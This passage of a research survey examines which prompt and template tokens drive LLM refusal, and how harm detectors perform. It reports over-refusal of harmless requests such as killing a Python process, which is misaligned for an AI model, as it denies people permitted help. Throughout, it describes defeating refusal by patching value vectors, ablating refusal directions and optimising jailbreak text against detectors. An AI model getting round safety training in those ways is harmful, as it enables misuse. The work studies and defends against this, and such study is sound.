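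Replacing the template's vectors in a few important heads had a large effect. Replacing the entire request's vectors had much less effect in most models, even across many more heads. When the model computes its first word, it seems to use evidence of harm mainly from the template tokens, which already contain information from the request.

The measure of compliance was a direction fitted to harmful and harmless requests, a proxy for actual replies. In a further experiment, Leong and colleagues kept the harmful request unchanged and replaced value vectors at the template positions while the model wrote its reply. The models then complied about as often as under established jailbreaks, and in some cases more often. The effect was especially clear in the 3B and 8B Llama 3 models, where some of the jailbreaks had little success.

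In Llama-3-8B, real jailbreaks that succeeded lowered the harm reading at every template position. When jailbreaks failed, the reading near the end of the template was low in the early layers but rose sharply in the middle layers, to about the level of a plain harmful request. A weak harm reading in the early layers could therefore still become strong before the reply began.

These experiments show that the template states strongly influence refusal. They don't show that the decision starts there, because those states contain information from the request, and some patching results suggest an earlier start.

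### Does a harm score reflect a judgement or a plan?

The clustering result implies that a score read at the last request token should reflect a judgement of the request, while one read at the last template token should reflect the model's plan. Mishra and colleagues treat any such score as a mixture of the two. They tested this on 15 open chat models of up to 32 billion parameters, using 38 "readers", or methods of turning hidden states into a score. Half of the readers used the last request token and half used the last template token. The methods included linear probes, small neural networks, refusal directions and Latent Guard, the detector that Zhao and colleagues built from their harm clusters.

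Latent Guard measures how similar a prompt's hidden state $h_\ell$ is to the average harmful state $\mu_\ell^+$ and the average harmless state $\mu_\ell^-$, then averages the difference over all layers:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^+\big) - \cos\big(h_\ell(x),\mu_\ell^-\big)\Big].$$

It flags the prompt if the result is zero or more. The original version reads the last request token, but the same formula works at the last template token.

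One way to test for a plan to refuse is to take only harmful requests and check whether the score is higher for those the model refused. The score at the last request token was higher for refused requests, with an AUROC of 0.71. But a classifier given only the text of the request reached 0.62 on the same test, because some requests look worse than others and every model tends to refuse those more often.

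Mishra and colleagues therefore compared models on requests where one refused and the other answered. For models A and B, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's refusals on these requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

In this invented example, the two models disagree on four requests:

| Request | Model that refuses | A's score | B's score, if it matches A's | B's score, if it follows B's plan |
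|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If A's score follows A's refusals, it should be higher on requests 1 and 2 than on 3 and 4. It is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so $\pi_{AB} = 0.75$. If B has the same scores as A, the request that B refuses has the higher score in only one pair, so $\pi_{BA} = 0.25$ and $\Pi = 0$. If B has the scores in the last column instead, the request that B refuses has the higher score in three pairs, so $\pi_{BA} = 0.75$ and $\Pi = 0.5$.

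A score that depends only on the text cancels out in this way, however well it detects harm, so $\Pi$ is positive only if the score follows each model's own behaviour.

On 1,048 prompts, Latent Guard had a median $\Pi$ of 0.04 at the last request token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the model's probability of typical refusal openings had a $\Pi$ of 0.45. Mishra and colleagues labelled behaviour with the full template, so these results support the two-position finding without relying on runs that lacked the template. In early layers, the last template token tracked the model's decision no more closely than the last request token did, but its link to the decision began to strengthen at about 40% to 50% of the model's depth.

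The test can't detect any part of a plan that all the models form in the same way at the request's end, because that part would cancel out too. Mishra and colleagues also tested only the two endpoints, so they could have missed a judgement spread over several tokens.

### Which position gives the better warning?

A judgement that is independent of the model's decision could be used to flag harmful requests that the model is about to answer. To test whether Latent Guard flags such requests, Mishra and colleagues reworded 2,248 existing requests so that their surface features were misleading. They added misspellings, slang, persuasive justifications or jailbreak wrappers to the harmful requests, and jailbreak wrappers or violent-sounding words to the harmless ones, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination".

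For a fair comparison, each detector was set to flag the same share of harmless prompts as the model itself refused, typically 4.5%. The table gives medians over the 15 models. The word-frequency and sentence-embedding classifiers use only the text, while Llama Guard 3 is a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | – | 32% |
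| Latent Guard, last request token | 0.62 | 23% |
| Linear probe, last request token | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 33% |
| Latent Guard, last template token | 0.78 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |

At the last request token, Latent Guard ranked the prompts worse than the word-frequency classifier did in every model. That classifier had 2,000 training examples per class and Latent Guard had only 100, but giving Latent Guard the same 2,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe ranked the prompts better than Latent Guard and about as well as the sentence-embedding classifier trained on the same examples. It ranked clearly better than the sentence-embedding classifier only on persuasively worded requests, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

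Moving Latent Guard to the last template token raised its median catch rate to 44%, compared with a median of 32% for refusal. The median gain over refusal within a single model was smaller, about 7 percentage points. Refusal did not clearly beat Latent Guard in any model.

Most of the gain appears to come from following the model's decision more closely than a yes-or-no refusal label can:

- Detectors built as refusal directions caught 40% to 45%, about the same as Latent Guard at this position.
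- The refusal label came from matching stock phrases, which misses many partial refusals. When an outside language model checked 135 harmful prompts that the label counted as answered, only 13 of the replies gave harmful help.
- Training a linear probe on more harm labels made it worse at this position. With 100 examples per class it caught 8 points more than refusal, but with 2,000 it caught slightly less, and its score followed the model's decision less closely.

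Of the 38 readers, every one with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 caught more than refusal did, and none with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less was clearly better than refusal.

A score that follows the model's decision to refuse is also wrong when that decision is wrong. Qwen3-8B at first declined a harmless request for help assassinating procrastination, and only the reading at the last template token flagged it. When a prompt presented the question as fraud prevention, Gemma-3-12B explained how people fabricate invoices, and neither reading flagged the request. The template reading did flag some harmful requests that models answered in full, so it doesn't match refusal exactly, but it gives little protection when the model is entirely willing to help.

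These results look very different from those of Zhao and colleagues. In their tests on Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold at which each detector flags a request. Mishra and colleagues found that, at its standard threshold, Llama Guard flagged only 11% of persuasively worded requests whose plain versions it had flagged, even though it still ranked them well.

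The probe's threshold also helps explain why activation probes can seem to detect jailbreaks that models answer. With a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts, the linear probe flagged 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But of the harmless reworded prompts, the probe flagged 35%, while the models refused only 4.5%.

### The token that ends the request

Some of the harm signal measured at the last request token may come from the token itself. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a difference of means at this position can reflect wording. Punctuation could have the same effect.

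The hidden state at a full stop differs from the state at a word. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the harmful examples end in a word, but only 20% of the harmless ones do. Let $w$ be the average state at a final word and $p$ the average state at any other ending, and assume that harm itself makes no difference at all. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one still gives

$$(0.8w + 0.2p) - (0.2w + 0.8p) = 0.6\,(w - p).$$

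The result would look like a harm direction and separate the two sets fairly well, but a user could raise the score by leaving off the full stop. The last template token is less prone to this problem because it is the same for every request, although its state can still reflect how the request ended.

A score based on punctuation would also pass the disagreement test, because it depends only on the text and its $\Pi$ would therefore be zero. Mishra and colleagues' result at the last request token thus shows that the reading is largely independent of the model's decision, but not that it is a judgement of harm. If part of Latent Guard's score came from the way requests end, that could also explain its weak performance on reworded prompts. Its harmful and harmless examples come from different collections, which may differ in punctuation.

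The reply inversion test is evidence that the harm direction encodes more than punctuation. If the vector only distinguished full stops from words, there would be no obvious reason for adding it to change the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". The direction can still encode both punctuation and harm, though, and the harm component may be responsible for the change.

Better-matched examples would help. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) computes its harm directions from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. This keeps the directions from merely reflecting differences in topic, such as harmful requests being more often about chemistry. But two requests on the same topic can still end in different tokens, so the endings need matching as well.

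Another reason for caution is that most studies of the two positions use one released version of each model, so some of their details may be specific to that training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 pretraining runs, covering 25 sets of training data with three random seeds each. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Across prompts, the failure rates of two models built on the same pretraining run correlated at 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.81 when the pretraining runs differed only in their random seed. These figures concern refusals, not hidden states.

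### Does waiting for the first reply tokens help?

If the template tokens already encode the model's plan, a probe trained on them should predict what the reply will be like. Li and colleagues trained such a probe on the last token of the prompt, including the chat template. Other language models provided the labels by judging whether each reply was safe. Li and colleagues then tested the probe on requests that were not in the training data.

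For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.983. It reached 0.973 on harmful requests alone, so it was doing more than separating harmful from harmless requests. The other models scored lower, at 0.938 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.899 for Mistral-7B and 0.889 for Qwen3-8B.

A separate experiment compared four reading positions: the middle of the prompt, its final token, the first reply token, and the average over the first eight reply tokens. Using the best reading of the reply instead of the best reading of the prompt changed the AUROC for predicting behaviour by between −0.003 and +0.009, so waiting for the reply to begin gave almost no improvement. The best AUROC for behaviour anywhere in the experiment was 0.941, which left room for improvement.

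The midpoint reading used whichever token lay halfway through the prompt, whatever its meaning. Li and colleagues could read harm with an AUROC above 0.95 across the middle and late layers at the final prompt token and at both reply positions, but they do not include the midpoint in that result. Halfway through the prompt, a model may not yet have reached the words that make a request harmful.

This comparison of positions had weaker controls than the 0.983 result. The same requests could appear in both training and test data, and the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The models also continued raw text instead of replying through their chat templates, so the experiment can't show how much the template tokens contribute.

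Still, we would expect only a small gain if the plan is mostly complete before the reply. If the state at the final prompt token already strongly favours one kind of opening, seeing the first word adds little. That word should be more informative when the model is close to evenly split, or when someone else forces the opening.

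## Which tokens, when altered, change whether the model refuses?

Copying a hidden state from a harmful request into a harmless one can make a model refuse the harmless request. This works at the harmful word, at the token just after it and at some of the template tokens, though at different layers. Causing a refusal by changing one token's hidden state doesn't show that refusal normally depends on that token. Researchers disagree about which position matters most, partly because they used short prompts and measured different things.

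### Copying harm into a harmless request

Hu and colleagues used activation patching to measure the effect of each position. Starting with the bomb and cake requests on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they copied states from the bomb run into the cake run at one position and three consecutive layers at a time. They checked whether each patch produced a full refusal and measured the cross-entropy loss of "I'm sorry" as the start of the reply, which is lower when the model gives this opening a higher probability.

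A lower loss does not always mean that the model refuses, because "I'm sorry" and "I'm happy to help" both begin with "I'm". Some patches lowered the loss without producing a refusal.

Patches at "How to make a" had no effect because the states there are identical in both runs. At "bomb", patches from the early layers onwards changed whether the model refused. An early state at that position mostly encodes the word itself, so copying it into the cake run is much like changing the word in the prompt.

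Patching the question mark in early layers had almost no effect, because the token is the same in both requests, but patching it in the middle layers had the strongest effect of all. Hu and colleagues call this position the refusal onset. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last template token.

They then repeated the experiment with 40 pairs of requests, aligned at the harmful word, and counted how often each patch caused a refusal. The pattern was similar. Patches at the harmful word worked at all depths, and those on the next few tokens worked best in the middle layers. Further along, patches worked less often and only in deeper layers. We would expect this shift if evidence of harm spreads forward through attention, because a later token's early-layer states would not yet contain that evidence.

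*Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 post about Llama-2-7b-chat, describes a similar path. It used 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a bomb." and compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Sure" as the first word. Patches changed the result at the object word ("bomb" in this example) in early layers, at the first template token in layers 5 to 15, and at the last template token in late layers. The post mentions no such effect at the full stop between the object and the template, so the signal doesn't always build up on the next token.

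With the patch at the first template token, the model declined to explain "how to make a pie or any other harmful or illegal item". The reply was still about a pie, so the patch had transferred the harmfulness of the bomb request but not the bomb itself. A patch at the object word can't separate a request's harmfulness from its object.

### Is the onset token simply the end of the request?

In "How to make a bomb?", the refusal onset is the question mark, which is also the last token of the request. This agrees with the earlier finding that models register harm at the last request token. An earlier onset would contradict that finding.

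Hu and colleagues also compared the onset token with the final token of the prompt, using 160 pairs and two 3-billion-parameter models. In Llama-3.2-3B, when they patched a single position across three layers, patching the onset token caused refusals in more than 60% of cases at its best layer, compared with about 30% for the final token. The onset window also did better when they patched three tokens, but the final window did slightly better with six.

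Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to overlap, because the last six tokens of short prompts include the onset. Llama 3's template has five tokens after the request, so a six-token window ending at the last template token includes only the last token of the request. If the onset is in that window, it must be that token or part of the template. For such prompts, the experiment can only compare the end of the request with the end of the template, and doesn't test the middle of the request.

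The single-token comparison may also favour the onset because a patch there has a longer-lasting effect. The model can attend to a patched state inside the request throughout its reply. A late-layer patch at the last template token mainly affects the first word, and the model can still draw on the ordinary cake request for the rest. It can begin with "I'm" and continue with "happy to help", which counts as a failed patch.

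*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that adding a harm direction once at layer 10 of a multilingual model made refusal words more likely when read from that layer, but the gain faded within about two layers and never reached the output. Adding the direction again at every step of the reply restored refusals, with a recovery score of 0.65.

Hu and colleagues found better evidence for an effect in the middle of a request in three longer examples they ran on Qwen2.5-7B. One compares a request for a guide to "hack my neighbor's Wi-Fi" with the same request using "identify" instead of "hack". The effect on refusal starts at "hack" and continues over the next tokens, before the request ends. The model's state in mid-sentence can therefore be enough to cause refusal, but three examples don't show how often this happens.

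### What a successful patch proves

A patch at "my" can cause refusal even if the model doesn't decide to refuse at that token, because every later token can attend to the altered state. The patch may only supply evidence of harm that the template tokens then turn into a refusal. Leong and colleagues got compliance by changing only what attention read from the template, which suggests that the template does play this role.

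One way to check would be to patch the middle of the request while holding all the template tokens except the last at their harmless values. If the model still refused, the last template token must have received information about the harm directly from the request. Hu and colleagues did not run this test.

They also patched only from harmful to harmless requests, and acknowledge that this tests whether a state is sufficient for refusal, not whether it is necessary. In Llama 2, tests of sufficiency and necessity gave different results. *Refusal mechanisms* identified six attention heads whose outputs, copied at the first template token and doubled in strength, made the model refuse harmless requests. At normal strength, the same patch produced only a warning about harmful ingredients. But the model still strongly refused harmful requests when these heads were switched off or given their outputs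 from harmless requests, so other parts of the model must also have been able to trigger refusal.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar result at the final token. Copying the output of any one of 15 attention heads from a prompt that the model answered into one that it refused did not change the outcome for any of 10 harmful requests. For harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, even the best heads changed only 3 of 49. Since a single head carries only a small part of the state, this suggests that the decision is spread over many components, not that the final token is unimportant.

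Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, also distinguish where refusal depends on a signal from where the model computes that signal. Audio language models attach a speech component to a text model. Foo and Lee gave such models spoken requests, removed a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured the change in refusal margin, which compares the scores of refusal and compliance words at the start of the reply.

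In Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction separated the requests almost perfectly at layer 8, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing it there lowered the margin by only 0.10, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. But removing the directions from layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate for the loss of one early direction, so a small effect from removing it at a single layer doesn't rule out a role for that layer. The joint test doesn't prove this, because removing the direction at layer 15 alone also has a large effect.

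A large change in the margin also didn't always change the reply. Removing the direction lowered the margin by a similar amount in all four models, but it turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in Qwen2.5-Omni, 49% in Voxtral, 10% in Ultravox and none in DeSTA. An experiment that scores only the first word can therefore overstate how much a patch changes the model's behaviour.

### Why the end of the prompt can look decisive

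Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, patched in the opposite direction, from harmless to harmful. They used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen part of the model. They divided each prompt into quarters and found by far the largest effect in the final quarter, mostly in late layers.

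The measure compares probabilities for the next token. Let $P_{\text{harmful}}$ and $P_{\text{harmless}}$ be the model's predictions for the two prompts, and $P^{*}$ its prediction for the harmful prompt after patching. The indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert - \lVert P^{*} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert,$$

where the distance adds up the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. As an invented example, if the two predictions start 1.2 apart and patching reduces this to 0.9, the effect is 0.3. A negative value means that patching moved the prediction further from the harmless one.

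The choice of prompts makes a large effect near the end likely. One pair asks for a tutorial on making a bomb or a book, and differs only in the last two words, the article and the noun. All the earlier states are identical, so patching them can't change anything. Other pairs differ sooner, but in late layers, patching the final quarter is still more likely to have a large effect, because the next-token prediction comes from the last position alone. A late patch anywhere else has few layers left to influence that position.

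The measure also isn't specific to refusal. In the bomb and book example, the most likely next token for the harmful prompt was "calor", and patching some late layers changed it to "shelter". Neither word begins a refusal or a tutorial. Ganguli and Moraffah interpret the change as a bypass of the model's safety training, but the result shows only that the predicted token changed. Most of the six models they tested were base models, which have had no training to refuse.

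Ganguli and Moraffah's results by layer are also puzzling. If two prompts have the same length, replacing all the hidden states at one layer with those from the harmless run should make the rest of the computation identical to that run, so the effect should be as large as possible whichever layer is patched. They report effects near zero in the middle layers and below zero in the last. Their patches may not have replaced the full states, or the two prompts may not have lined up. The study is therefore weak evidence against an earlier refusal onset.

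Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, offer a better way to reconcile the positions. They started with successful jailbreaks and looked for the fewest changes that would make the model refuse again. Each change copies one component of one token's state from the plain version of the request, which the model refused. The components come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits hidden states into many directions that people can try to interpret.

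At each step, the method estimates which component to change, and at which token, to bring the model's prediction for the first reply token closest to its prediction for the plain request. It makes that change, then recalculates the estimates before choosing the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the refusal's first token took about six changes on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

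The method changed different tokens at different layers. At layer 3, it mostly changed tokens in the request. At layer 7, the changes did not fall mainly on either the request or the template, and by layer 15 they were mostly on template tokens, along with some punctuation in the request. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar pattern. For one jailbreak that told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode", two changes at layer 11 were enough to make it refuse: strengthening a component associated with harmful requests at the template's word "assistant", and weakening a component associated with harmless coding questions at a punctuation mark in the request.

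This suggests that the important position moves towards the end of the prompt in deeper layers. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found that refusal-related components were most active on the template tokens, and suggested that harmful tokens earlier in the prompt activate these components. Studies may therefore find different positions because they look at different layers.

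Kumar and Ahuja had to match tokens between prompts of very different lengths, so they repeated or skipped states from the plain request. A copied state could therefore come from an unrelated word. Other matching schemes gave similar results, but the method is better at separating the request from the template than at identifying an exact word.

### Heads that detect and heads that refuse

Attention heads move information between tokens, so studying them may show how harmful content in the middle of a request affects the reply. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for two kinds of head in six chat models, using pairs of requests such as "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" and the same request with "bomb" replaced by "model".

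At the final input token, a detection head attends more to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement. For example, a head that gives 30% of its weight to "bomb" but 5% to "model" would score 0.25 on that pair. Chu and colleagues found these heads mainly in early and middle layers. While the model writes its reply, a refusal head's output points towards the average state of a refusal and away from that of a helpful answer.

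To test whether the first kind drives the second, Chu and colleagues swapped only the detection heads' outputs between paired runs. They measured how much of the difference in refusal-head activity this explained:

| Model | Harmless outputs into harmful run | Harmful outputs into harmless run |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
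| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In every model, adding the harm signal had a larger effect than removing it. We would expect this if refusal has several possible triggers. LLaMA-3 appears to rely little on this signal.

These results can't show which position matters most, because the definitions already fix the positions. A head counts as a detection head only if it attends directly from the final input token to the harmful word. If one head moved the harm signal from "bomb" to "using", and another moved it from there to the final token, neither would count. Some of the unexplained activity could come through such indirect routes, including ones that pass through the template.

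In Qwen3-4B, refusal heads chosen by their activity during the reply already gave an average refusal signal of 0.98 at the last prompt token for harmful requests, compared with 0.36 for harmless requests designed to look harmful and 0.26 for neutral ones. Part of the refusal computation was therefore under way before the model had written anything, so choosing heads this way doesn't show that refusal starts in the reply.

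MLP neurons are also part of the mechanism. Chu and colleagues identified "safety neurons" whose outputs point in the same direction as refusal. Removing these neurons weakened the refusal heads even more than removing the detection heads did. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components had little effect.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, found a similar split between attention and MLPs in 18 pairs of base and chat models. Harm was easier to detect from attention outputs, especially in early layers, while late MLPs in the chat models did more to favour refusal words over compliance words. Altering attention in earlier layers changed how strongly the model favoured refusal, but resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that change. They made these comparisons just before the answer began, so the results distinguish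 the components' roles but can't show which tokens in the request matter most.

### A detector that reads every token

If evidence of harm is strongest shortly after the harmful word, a detector might catch more jailbreaks by reading all the tokens. Hu and colleagues built one, SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator), that takes every token's hidden states from a block of about 11 middle layers. Small filters scan these states, each covering three neighbouring layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens. SALO keeps each filter's highest response across the text and combines these into one score.

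Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts, after removing known jailbreaks. They then set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, and did the same for a linear probe. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful prompts caught by the probe, then by SALO. GCG adds an optimised string of tokens after the request, while AutoDAN searches for jailbreaks in fluent language.

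| Model | Plain requests | Forced opening | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% / 99% | 97% / 99% | 83% / 88% | 99% / 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% / 99% | 68% / 99% | 71% / 97% | 32% / 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% / 98% | 87% / 99% | 64% / 85% | 99% / 100% |

SALO did much better than the probe on Mistral, but its gains were smaller on Qwen. On AutoDAN, the probe already matched SALO for the other two models. SALO succeeds against forced openings partly because causal attention prevents the opening from altering the model's states at the earlier request tokens.

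The text that GCG adds can't alter those states either, yet SALO caught fewer of these attacks than of plain requests. This may be because the added tokens give the filters new places to respond, and SALO can treat some of those responses as evidence that a prompt is harmless. When Hu and colleagues optimised the added text against SALO, detection on 70 prompts fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. Few of these attacks also produced harmful replies, but the search ran for only 50 steps, and a longer search might have done better.

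SALO's main advantage seems to come from finding a strong signal wherever it occurs, and its results don't show that it detects a particular sequence of steps towards refusal. On Llama, a version that processed each token separately detected 99% of plain requests, 99% of forced openings, 80% of GCG attacks and 98% of AutoDAN prompts, so context from neighbouring tokens and layers helped mainly against GCG. Averaging over tokens instead of taking the highest response reduced detection of AutoDAN to zero.

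That signal may reflect harm rather than refusal, because SALO's training labels describe the prompts, not the model's replies. It may also be absent if the model doesn't understand the request. Hu and colleagues warn that text in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and symbols, may not trigger SALO if the model fails to decode it. They recommend decoding such text first or using a separate filter alongside SALO.

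## What happens when the last words reverse a request's meaning?

Some requests sound harmful, or harmless, until their last few words show otherwise. The model can't revise the hidden states it has already computed for the earlier words, so any correction has to happen in the tokens that remain. Experiments on ordinary sentences suggest that such corrections are often incomplete. No published study appears to have tracked a harm score through such a reversal, so the evidence on requests is indirect.

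### Garden-path requests

A garden-path sentence leads readers towards one interpretation and then rules it out. In "The old man the boat", "man" turns out to be a verb. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026) explain in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* that people slow down most at the word that rules out their first interpretation and at the words just after it.

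A garden-path request misleads about harm in the same way. "How do I kill a Python process?" sounds alarming until "process" shows it is about software. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) notes that such a request contains the whole phrase "how to kill a python", which by itself could be about a snake.

The last words can also make a seemingly harmless request harmful. "How do I change the delivery address on a parcel so that my neighbour's order comes to me?" begins like a customer service question, but its final clause describes a theft. Replacing the final "me" with "her" could make the request harmless.

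A stated purpose can change a model's reply even when the information requested is the same. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered one prompt but refused a more openly malicious prompt for the same information.

### What the model can still change

With causal attention, the states before the reversing word's position $r$ are the same whichever word appears there. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, including the template, a correction can therefore happen only in the states at the last $n - r + 1$ positions. For the Python request in Llama 3, assuming that "process" is one token, those positions hold "process", the question mark and the five template tokens after it.

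The states at "kill" therefore keep whatever the model computed before it reached "process". At later tokens, the model can give those states less weight, combine them with the new word or add a signal that offsets them. If it does none of these, its first reading can still affect the reply.

### Repair and reanalysis

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, distinguish two ways a model could correct its first reading of a sentence. In repair, the model still uses what it computed for that reading, such as a signal that a noun is an object, but selects from it or overrides it. In reanalysis, the model uses only information that doesn't depend on either reading, such as which words the sentence contains, and may work out the structure from scratch. If the last words of a request reverse its meaning, a model doing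 repair would use its earlier harm signal and correct for it, while a model doing reanalysis would ignore that signal.

Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in two small models. They started with fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, the bill is what the politician signed, but if "was" comes next, the bill is the subject of a new clause. They then looked for features that made one continuation more likely than the other.

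In Pythia-70m, more than half of the features for each reading were active at the same time. The model therefore had some information about the less likely reading before it was needed.

In a test for repair, Gemma-2-2B read complete sentences and answered questions about them. For example, it read "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled, and was asked "Did the boy feed the chicken?" It answered 83% of questions correctly for one type of sentence and 71% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. If it had repaired its first reading, the features that distinguished the readings earlier should also have influenced its answers. But they made up at most 0.2% of the combined set of important features, and strengthening or suppressing them changed accuracy very little.

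Gemma didn't appear to reanalyse the sentences either, because the features that most influenced its answers were unrelated to sentence structure. Some promoted "Yes" and were often active on phrases such as "Of course".

This result doesn't rule out either process. Hanna and Mueller examined how the model answered a later question, not what it computed at the word that resolved the ambiguity. Their feature sets were also incomplete, and they estimate that explaining Gemma's full behaviour would take more than 1,000 features.

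### How much of the first reading remains?

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, measured whether a dropped reading affects later text. One sentence was "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted. After each sentence, Ding presented a fragment about something else and measured how strongly the model favoured treating its noun as an object:

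$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby}).$$

A higher $L$ after the garden-path sentence could mean that the object reading persists. The missing comma or the verb "hunted" could also raise $L$, so Ding compared four versions of the sentence. The values below are invented.

| First sentence | $L$ (invented) |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.0 |
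| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.3 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.2 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | −0.3 |

Without the comma, "hunted" raises $L$ by 0.7 compared with "slept". With the comma, which prevents the misreading, it raises $L$ by only 0.1. The difference, 0.6, is the effect that remains from the abandoned misreading.

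Ding studied 24 open models, ranging from 124 million to 70 billion parameters, and used 22 of them in the main comparison. The residue was positive in all 22 and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubled the odds of the object reading. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the man really did hunt the deer. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the residue raised the share of continuations containing an object by an average of 5 percentage points.

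Ding used activation patching to find where the residue came from, replacing the hidden states of "the deer" in nine models with those from the version with a comma. This left 37% of the residue on average, and almost none in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states of "ran into the woods" left the residue almost unchanged. The models were therefore still using states computed before the correction when they processed later text.

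The states after the correction instead led models to predict the corrected structure, mainly when another garden-path sentence followed. A model can therefore represent the new reading while the old one still influences it.

Information can also keep affecting a model's predictions after an explicit correction. Ding gave nine models statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the original statement still shifted predictions towards Thursday, compared with a control in which Thursday was the day of a dinner. Blocking the answer's direct attention to the original statement left this shift intact in six of the nine models. The shift disappeared when Ding blocked all later positions from attending to that statement, so the correction may help carry the old information forward.

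By analogy, the states at "kill" might still push a model towards refusal after "process" has appeared. But Ding's sentences had nothing to do with harm and were given to the models without chat templates, so we can't assume the residue would be the same size for refusals.

Wrong answers to comprehension questions are less direct evidence of a persistent first reading. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" People answered these correctly 37% of the time, and simple questions, such as whether the deer ran, 95% of the time. The best model in the study, o1-preview from 2024, averaged 78%.

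However, the 37% includes reordered sentences such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which aren't garden-path sentences. For people, whether the noun was a plausible object of the verb mattered more than word order. Men often hunt deer, so readers may assume that this man hunted the deer even if they parse the sentence correctly. Ding also found that models' comprehension errors on individual sentences didn't rise with the residue. Similarly, a model that refuses the Python request may be reacting to "kill" wherever it appears, without being misled by word order.

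### Harmless requests with alarming words

XSTest, the collection of alarming-sounding prompts used in several experiments above, measures this kind of refusal. It has 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. The harmless prompts include words with two meanings, figurative language and alarming verbs with harmless targets (*IndicGuard*, 2026). *XSTest* (2023), which introduced the collection, attributes unnecessary refusals to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to particular words. Instead of explaining how to blow up a balloon, one version of Llama 2 replied that the question was "not meaningful".

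Leading models now do very well on this test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores between 0.95 and 0.99 for six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which covers 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. In August 2026, Jordan ran 7,664 prompts from ten public collections on six commercial models and also found the classic tests of unnecessary refusal close to saturated (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*).

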